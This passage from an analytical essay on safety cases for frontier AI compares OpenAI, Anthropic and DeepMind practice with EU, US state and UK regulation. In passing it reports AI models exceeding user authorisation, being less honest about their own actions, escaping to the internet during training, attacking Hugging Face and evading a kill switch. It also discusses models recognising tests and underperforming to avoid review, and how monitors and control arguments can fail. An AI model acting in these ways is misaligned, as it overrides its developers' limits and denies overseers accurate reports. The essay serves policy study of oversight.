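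The safety case should also list the events that would invalidate it before the twelve months are up. For the coding agent, these could be a new version of the model, wider permissions, a monitor outage, a review exercise in which more than one fault in 100 goes undetected, or any serious unauthorised action that isn't on the list of hazards. Each event needs a named person who will be told when it happens and can switch the agent off.

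### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Buhl and colleagues meant safety cases to inform decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and the York critics complained that AI companies start them too late. OpenAI partly answered that complaint on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, often with tools, so the model can do damage during training. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but for now calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

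The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Staff and AI agents should check the training tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further work. They should attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit. An alert should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

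OpenAI's approval process for training runs comes closest to what safety engineers ask for. According to Bu's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. If staff discover something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause every affected run.

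This is similar to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the doubters' work goes to a reader who can act on it. The review of DeepMind's scheming case had no such reader. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and they may all be relying on the same document.

The published guidelines are a policy rather than one of the four documents. Much of the text is a list of precautions, and a team that recorded which ones it had taken would in effect produce a compliance report. The team would still have to argue that the precautions are enough for the model it is training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing risks, which leaves out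 those that nobody thought of.

The guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model, inside the company or outside it, so they wouldn't apply to the coding agent once it is in use. OpenAI filled part of this gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. Staff will probably reuse standard justifications for many of these tasks, which is reasonable only if someone checks that the justification fits each new task.

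Some of the new safeguards are specific enough for an auditor to check. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new control system stops a model within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop it, so most of the delay comes before the decision. If the coding agent's developer used the same limits, the agent could finish about 110 more tasks in the hour before anyone stopped it.

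#### Whether a bad result stops OpenAI

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described this as a normal business decision, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes cancel a release, but safety and commercial interest both favoured cancelling this one, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

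The pauses in training are better evidence because they were expensive. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", and acknowledged that its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet, then resumed on 1 October with the models running without internet access. However, both pauses followed incidents, and a safety case should be able to stop a run before an incident happens.

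*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that top executives ignored two employees who emailed them months before the models escaped, worried that nobody was monitoring the models properly during testing. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, later left and called its safety culture broken, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, a problem that an auditor would have missed by checking only that the company had a kill switch.

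These accounts come from critics, and OpenAI has changed its procedures since the summer. The accounts are still relevant to how useful a veto is, because a veto helps only if the people who hold it hear bad news and are willing to use their veto.

#### What OpenAI's assessors may see

Outsiders began to get access in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

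- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together these would make a good part of a safety case about scheming, written as claims that an outsider can try to refute. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

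Transluce will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases during a six-week assessment of the company's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For the coding agent's argument, they will produce evidence about the model and its monitors, but little about whether staff follow the rules or act on alarms. In September, Altman pledged to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the agreements a retreat from that pledge and argue that the agreements make it easy for the company to hide things.

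### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning. In 2024 its researchers sketched safety arguments for future models. They wrote that a full safety case would need detailed quantitative assessments, could run to hundreds of pages, and would ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The risk reports that Anthropic now publishes under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy are closer to full safety cases than those sketches were, but they state their conclusions in words rather than as a numerical bound.

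A pilot report in October 2025 set the pattern. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, inside or outside the company, was "very low but not negligible". It combined three arguments: the models probably had no consistent dangerous goals (trustworthiness), they weren't good enough at complex sabotage to avoid detection (inability), and Anthropic's safeguards would catch much of what they tried (control). It then went through particular ways a model might do damage, such as sabotaging safety research.

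Combining them gives some protection against an error in any one. But the first two both depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test can behave well and hide its abilities at the same time. DeepMind's two lines of argument shared this flaw.

A verdict of "very low" is also hard to check because there is no defined boundary between "very low" and "low". If one reader takes it to mean 1 in 10,000 a year and another 1 in a million, both can agree with Anthropic even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The verdict doesn't include a reason why that level of risk is acceptable. The coding agent's limit may be too generous, but a reviewer can tell when the agent has exceeded it.

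#### What METR accepted and disputed

METR read drafts of Anthropic's pilot report, with and without redactions, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It accepted the report's conclusion about the models covered, but not every argument for it. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and warned that its own methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. It also expected the report's techniques to become insufficient once models could subvert the tests.

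METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a revised draft of the report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

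That last piece of evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A reviewer who needs it can support a decision to keep a model on the market, but gives less support to the decision to launch it. The record was also short. If the chance of a major incident were the same every week, five quiet weeks would give a 95% upper bound of:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45% a week

Weeks without an observed incident are good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against rare disasters or sabotage that takes months to have an effect.

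METR objected most sharply to the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the survey evidence because METR's own research had found that people answering similar surveys give poorly calibrated estimates. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. A safety engineer would call that a missing hazard, which more data about full automation wouldn't address.

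#### Who can act on an Anthropic report

Anthropic's risk reports are close to being safety cases. Each contains a claim about specified models and an argument that a reviewer can check for weak steps, but no measurable limit on risk or justification for one. Anthropic still decides whether to release a model, and an unfavourable report would not by itself stop a release, because version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. METR can publish its disagreement but cannot veto a release.

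Anthropic has also promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but an outside evaluator is meant to make a favourable finding more believable, and a commercial partnership takes away some of that benefit.

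Outsiders can also write the risk assessment themselves. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they know that someone outside the companies has judged how much it matters.

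### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

DeepMind is the only one of the three that makes a safety case a formal condition of some launches. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case before external release. DeepMind's staff develop and test safeguards, then argue that these reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The release should go ahead only if one of the company's own governance bodies judges the case adequate. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the same rule covers large-scale internal use. According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, the later version 3.1 also provides for safety cases, an assessment of residual risk and a governance review.

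As written, this gives an unfavourable result more power to stop a release than Anthropic's policy does. But the rule applies only after DeepMind finds that a model has reached one of the levels. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them, so the rule would not have required a safety case for it, and DeepMind's researchers published their scheming case as research. If the coding agent ran on a model that had reached none of the levels, DeepMind could give it write access to production code without a safety case, however weak the monitoring. Whether a model needs a safety case therefore depends largely on the tests for these levels, and a model that underperforms on them could avoid the review altogether.

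Outsiders can read the framework and DeepMind's published test results, but they can't read the safety cases behind its launch decisions or tell how often the governance body rejects one. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework* separates the quality of a document from confidence in its evidence, because a document can be well organised even when its evidence is unavailable. Outsiders can't judge the quality of an unpublished safety case or the evidence for it.

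| Developer | What the text is | Who decides | Can a bad result stop a release? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A policy that calls for documents approaching safety cases | Senior leaders, each with a veto over training runs | Yes, and it has, though the company judges what counts as bad | The guidelines, and reports from assessors with limited access |
| Anthropic | A risk report that is close to a safety case | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic chooses | The report with redactions, and METR's reviews |
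| Google DeepMind | A policy that requires a safety case above set capability levels | An internal governance body | Yes on paper, once a model reaches a level | The policy and published test results, but not the safety cases |

### Why developers hesitate to promise full safety cases

OpenAI's main reason is that new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system gradually and learns from what goes wrong.

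Gradual release can be part of a safety case if each stage is small enough that its failures are tolerable. The developer then has to argue only that the next stage is safe enough, using what it learned from the previous one. If a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, the developer has to make the safety argument before release, because learning from the failure would come too late.

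Better tests may not solve the problem soon. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as the tests move from a model to a system and then to several agents working together. DeepMind's reviewers wanted evidence about the whole system, including its tools, monitors and people, but tests of whole systems are the least reliable. Developers therefore have good reason to make modest claims and rely more on limits such as removing write access. They should still write out the argument for safety, because a decision to deploy assumes that the system is safe enough whether or not anyone explains why.

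Another obstacle is that developers can move on to new models faster than outsiders can review their documents. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after starting to roll out GPT-6 Astra, while the outside review of DeepMind's much narrower case took three months. When METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

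Developers could reuse the parts of a safety case that don't change with the model, such as how the network limits what an agent can reach, and rewrite only the claims about the model. But a reviewer would have to check that a more capable model doesn't undermine the reused parts, as it would if it could get past the network's defences. Companies also choose how fast they release models. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow its releases, and considers the added confidence worth the delay.

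Some of the evidence must stay confidential, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it. This justifies redacting the public version, but not keeping the argument from every outsider. Anthropic has already shown METR an unredacted report, showing that this can be done.

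## How regulators combine the documents

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company that wants to go ahead has its own people decide whether the safety argument is good enough. A law can give that decision to an outsider, as British law does for nuclear plants and offshore platforms, where the operator may not start until a regulator is satisfied. Laws on frontier AI mostly let the developer start and leave the authorities to object later.

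| | What the company must produce | Who checks it | Against what | If the authority is unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, frontier AI | A safety framework and a report on each model, if it follows the EU's code | The European Commission's AI Office | The company's own limits, which it has to justify | It can demand documents, test the model, require changes, impose fines, or restrict or recall the model |
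| California, frontier AI | A published framework and a report on each new model | The attorney general | Whether the company published the documents and followed its framework | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, frontier AI, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
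| UK, frontier AI | Nothing specific to frontier AI | AISI, if the company agrees | No legal standard | AISI can only advise |
| UK, offshore platforms | A safety case | The offshore safety regulator | Whether the operator controls major hazards as the law requires | The platform may not operate |
| UK, nuclear plants | A safety case | ONR | Whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable | ONR can refuse a licence, withhold permission or order a shutdown |

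### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission expects these developers to address, including loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. The Act does not state how much risk is acceptable.

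Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. The AI Act lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but grants a presumption of compliance only to those who follow formal European standards. A developer that does neither must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Martino Lena writes that a company signs the code to create a presumption of compliance, which overstates its effect under the Act.

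A company that signs must write two documents. The first is a framework for all its models with systemic risk. In it, the company defines measurable risk tiers, says which safeguards each tier needs, estimates when its models will reach the next tier and explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, and the company must reassess the framework at least once a year.

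The second document is a report on each model, with its test results, its safeguards and the findings of any outside evaluators. The company must also give its reasons for proceeding:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including any part outsiders played

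Suppose the developer of the hypothetical coding agent starts selling it to customers in Europe. Its report might contain this:

> The risk that the agent helps someone carry out a large cyberattack is acceptable because the agent fails every expert-level hacking task we set, with a margin to allow for six months of improvement in tools. This conclusion no longer holds if anyone gets the agent to complete such a task.

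That is a small safety case, and the code backs its expiry condition with a duty to update the report. The company must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined and, for its most capable models, at least every six months regardless.

The EU therefore requires developers to make a safety argument as part of complying with the law. The AI Office could check only that a justification exists, but it has grounds to ask whether the justification is right, because the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company whose justification is hopeless has arguably done neither. But the company chose the tiers and the limits, so an official who disagrees has to explain what the right limit would have been, and the Act doesn't provide one.

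Some of the most important judgements are easy to miss. Martino Lena takes two examples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as able but unwilling. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but deployed it anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. In a safety case, that would be a move from a control argument to a trustworthiness argument, and a reviewer would want to know why the trustworthiness argument is strong enough to support deployment when the control argument no longer is.

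The duties also have a gap for models used internally, as the coding agent was at first. They apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Under the Act's recitals, this excludes a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that only edits its developer's code might therefore be exempt. The internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face might also be exempt, at least until it broke out.

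#### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to correct problems. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

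The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

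On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The Commission is not known to have restricted or recalled a model.

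These are strong powers, but the Commission usually applies them to models already in use. A company must submit its model report by the time it places the model on the market, and in some circumstances it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office may therefore see the company's argument for the first time on launch day, and the model stays on sale if the Office doesn't respond.

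### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

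Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They send the same office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers the coding agent before its developer sells it, but only for catastrophic risks.

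Nobody in the state government has to read a framework and decide that it is good enough. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used as a basis for the law.

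That is a reasonable defence of a first law, and a reason not to treat a company's compliance with SB 53 as a finding that its models are safe. The Carnegie group says the law should not be the last step, and identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will matter most. Suppose one developer promises to run thirty named tests before every launch, and another promises "appropriate testing". If each skips a test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A law that enforces only what companies promise gives them a reason to promise less, unless the state requires detail. OpenAI and the Midas Project have already disagreed for most of a year about one ambiguous sentence.

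#### Two questions for an auditor

SB 53 did not require an outside audit. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI quoted the California report, which said transparency was not enough because companies can distort public understanding, as tobacco companies did.

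California answered part of this objection in 2026 with two laws on independent auditing. SB 813 centres on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI under state oversight. AB 1405 covers the auditors, including a state register and rules against conflicts of interest. Illinois passed SB 315, which follows California's model and adds annual audits from 2028.

What an audit will establish depends on which of two questions the auditor has to answer. Suppose the coding agent's developer promises in its framework to have staff review one session in every 100, chosen at random. An auditor can ask:

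1. Did staff review one session in 100?
2. Is one session in 100 enough?

The answer to the first question may be yes. With a million tasks a year, staff would review about 10,000 sessions. But if the agent took a serious unauthorised action in 100 of the million, the chance that reviewers would miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reviewers would also usually read a session after it had finished, when a single bad action might already have caused damage. To answer the second question, the auditor has to know what the agent could do and how much risk is acceptable, and working that out is most of the work of reviewing a safety case. If the law requires auditors to answer only the first question, the state gets a more reliable compliance report but still lacks the sufficiency premise.

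*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It proposes four assurance levels, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditors. The levels would help readers judge how far to trust an audit, not how safe the system is, since auditors at the highest level might reliably conclude that a system is dangerous. Auditors can judge whether a framework is adequate only as well as the relevant standards allow, and standards for frontier AI are still limited.

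Annual audits are also poorly suited to frontier AI. A developer that releases four models a year could launch and replace some of them between audits. The next audit would still show whether the company tends to keep its promises, which helps predict how it will treat its next model, but the audit would come too late to stop a bad launch.

#### The rule that New York dropped

New York nearly enacted a law that instead set a requirement about outcomes. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer defending itself would have needed to argue that its model's risk was reasonable, and a good safety case would have been the natural way to do it.

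Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with duties like California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The state will mainly check disclosure and conduct. It won't need to decide how much risk is reasonable, which makes the law easier to enforce but leaves that question open.

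### Britain's AI proposals and its older safety laws

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Companies let AISI test their models by agreement, and in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he told Reuters the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements stopped working. Within weeks, Martino Lena reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand. Anthropic was free to do so. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains that a parliamentary committee had found that British regulators cannot test models before release or block their release.

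On 18 November a committee of MPs called for much stronger rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protections, among them missing risk thresholds, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no power to stop a deployment. SCL, a British society for technology law, sets out the recommendations that follow from these:

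- **Safety evidence:** Developers of designated high-risk systems should have to substantiate their safety claims, and someone independent should scrutinise the assessment before deployment. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment.
- **Verification:** A new regulator, separate from AISI, should be able to require independent verification, and evaluators should get meaningful access to the systems.
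- **Thresholds:** Ministers should decide which risks society accepts, with technical evidence from AISI, and the regulator should enforce the limits.
- **Power to stop:** The regulator should be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service.

Together, these come much closer to a safety-case regime than any American state law does. How close would depend on who chooses the claims that developers must substantiate. If developers choose, a cautious company will make small claims, such as that it ran certain tests. To prevent this, Parliament would have to set the top-level claim itself, that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and require every developer of a high-risk system to argue for it.

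It is sensible for ministers to set the thresholds, since an engineer has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Writing a threshold that anyone can apply may be harder. A limit of one in a million on the yearly probability of some catastrophe would be clear, but no developer could show from tests that it had met the limit. Ministers might do better to combine a numerical goal with conditions that an inspector can check, such as no model reaching the internet during tests of its hacking ability.

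The government has not yet taken up the proposed bill. It normally replies to a committee within two months, so a response would be due around mid-January 2027. Answering MPs' questions on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. It also says that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies can decline that help. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that many of the Prime Minister's principles had appeared in the committee's report.

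#### How the regulator says no offshore

Britain has had a system for refusing permission to offshore operators since the reforms that followed the Piper Alpha disaster, so Parliament would not have to invent one. The operator of a new oil platform sends the regulator a safety case, normally at least six months before production starts. Specialists at the regulator read it, ask questions and send it back if they are not satisfied. The operator may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. Major changes also need the regulator's acceptance, and the operator has to review the whole case at least every five years. Independent specialists also verify the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident.

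Nuclear regulation works similarly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence, can name stages that the operator may not pass without its consent, and can order a plant to shut down. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators of petrochemical plants and railways have also required an approved safety case before granting a licence.

In the EU, an AI company writes a safety argument because it has to comply with a code, whereas an offshore operator writes its safety argument first and then has to comply with it. Departing from an accepted safety case is an offence. The operator's promises therefore start out as steps in an argument about its particular platform, and the regulator has already considered whether keeping them would be enough.

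An offshore platform also stays shut until the regulator has read and accepted its safety case, whereas people can go on using an AI model even if the AI Office has been too busy to read its model report. Acceptance doesn't guarantee safety, as the consultants' paperwork on the railways showed, but it does require the operator to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the platform.

### Should the law require safety cases for frontier AI?

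Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could be worthwhile in regulating the highest-risk systems, but that no approach is best everywhere. They list conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules, and frontier AI meets most of them. Nobody is confident about which precautions work, and rules are slow to change. There are only a few developers, who know far more about their models than officials do and can afford to write safety cases. A safety case also lets a company use any method it can defend, while a specific rule gives it no reason to invent a better safeguard than the one prescribed.

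#### Who has to prove what

A mandatory safety case also changes what happens when nobody is sure. Write p for the chance that a model is unsafe, H for the harm from releasing an unsafe one, and D for the cost of holding back a safe one. Refusing permission does less expected damage when:

pH > (1 − p)D

or p > D / (D + H)

If holding back a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing an unsafe one costs $100 billion, the regulator should refuse whenever the model has more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe. A company that was 95% sure its model was safe would not get permission. If releasing the unsafe model would cost only $2 billion, the cut-off rises to 33%, and the burden of proof matters much less. The case for making developers prove safety is therefore strong for catastrophic harms and fairly weak for ordinary ones.

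Opponents can dispute the value of D. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, argues in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that developers learn how to make models safe mainly from large-scale use, and that society has to spread AI widely to gain its defensive benefits. On this view, holding back a safe model costs far more than the developer's lost sales. If D is $20 billion in the first example, the cut-off rises to about 17%. Ball's point is a good one where early failures are small enough to learn from, but it is weaker for irreversible harms.

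A bill Anthropic has drafted for Congress puts the burden of proof on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would mean over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A 5% doubt about a safety argument would hardly meet that test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the leading labs have disclosed no incident that caused harm on that scale, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

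The draft does provide for outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who found a developer's argument unconvincing but saw no imminent risk would have nothing to report under that rule.

#### Whether a regulator could judge the argument

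A right to refuse is useful only to a regulator that can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Suppose that ten of every 100 models are unsafe, and that inexperienced reviewers reject half of the unsafe models and a tenth of the safe ones. They accept 86 models, of which five are unsafe. An accepted model therefore has about a 6% chance of being unsafe, compared with 10% before review, and the public may trust it more than this small improvement justifies.

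Expertise is scarce in government. Ball writes that the US administration hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and fired him within days. Britain is better placed because AISI already employs people who test frontier models. But AISI is not a regulator, and the MPs' committee wants it kept separate from the new regulator, which would therefore have to borrow AISI's specialists or compete with it for staff.

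The outside review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming took about four person-months. If nine developers each released four models a year, reviews of that size would take 144 person-months a year, or the full-time work of 12 people. Covering four kinds of risk instead of one might take 48 people. Their salaries would be affordable, but finding that many qualified people who don't already work for the developers would be harder.

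Delay would cost the companies more than the review itself. Ball points out that a developer recoups much of what it spent on a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a three-month review could use up half of it. A developer could shorten the wait by starting its safety case during training, when the York critics of AI safety cases think the work should start, and by showing drafts to the regulator.

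#### Capture and predictability

Close contact with companies can make a regulator less impartial. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this leaves more room for undue favours than checking compliance with a rule does. A regulator that never has to write detailed rules may also come to depend on the industry for its knowledge. Buhl and colleagues add that companies can also lobby the people who write rules, perhaps more easily.

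This is a practical worry because the pool of experts is small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI. A reviewer may therefore be assessing an argument made by a former colleague or a future employer, though these moves don't show that anyone's judgement is biased. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits themselves.

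Developers also want to know in advance what will satisfy the regulator, but in the United States in 2026 they didn't. The administration had set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, which Ball argues worked as a licensing regime with no known requirements. In June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, reportedly at the government's request. Ball writes that officials didn't know what would make them comfortable with a general release, so they would refuse every request.

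This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to give a regulator a veto, but it counts against a secret criterion more than against safety cases. An offshore operator can't be certain the regulator will accept its safety case either, but it knows what the case has to show and can read the guidance that the regulator's staff use.

A government can combine methods by writing plain rules for precautions that people already understand, such as checking that a test environment has no live internet connection, and requiring a safety case for the rest of the risk. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could first require developers to submit safety cases without having the power to block a launch, and gain that power if there is evidence that future models pose serious risks. The danger of waiting is that the evidence may come from an accident, but officials would have read a few dozen safety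 cases before they had to reject one. The AI Office is already getting some of that practice from the EU's model reports. Courts could also use an old safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent.
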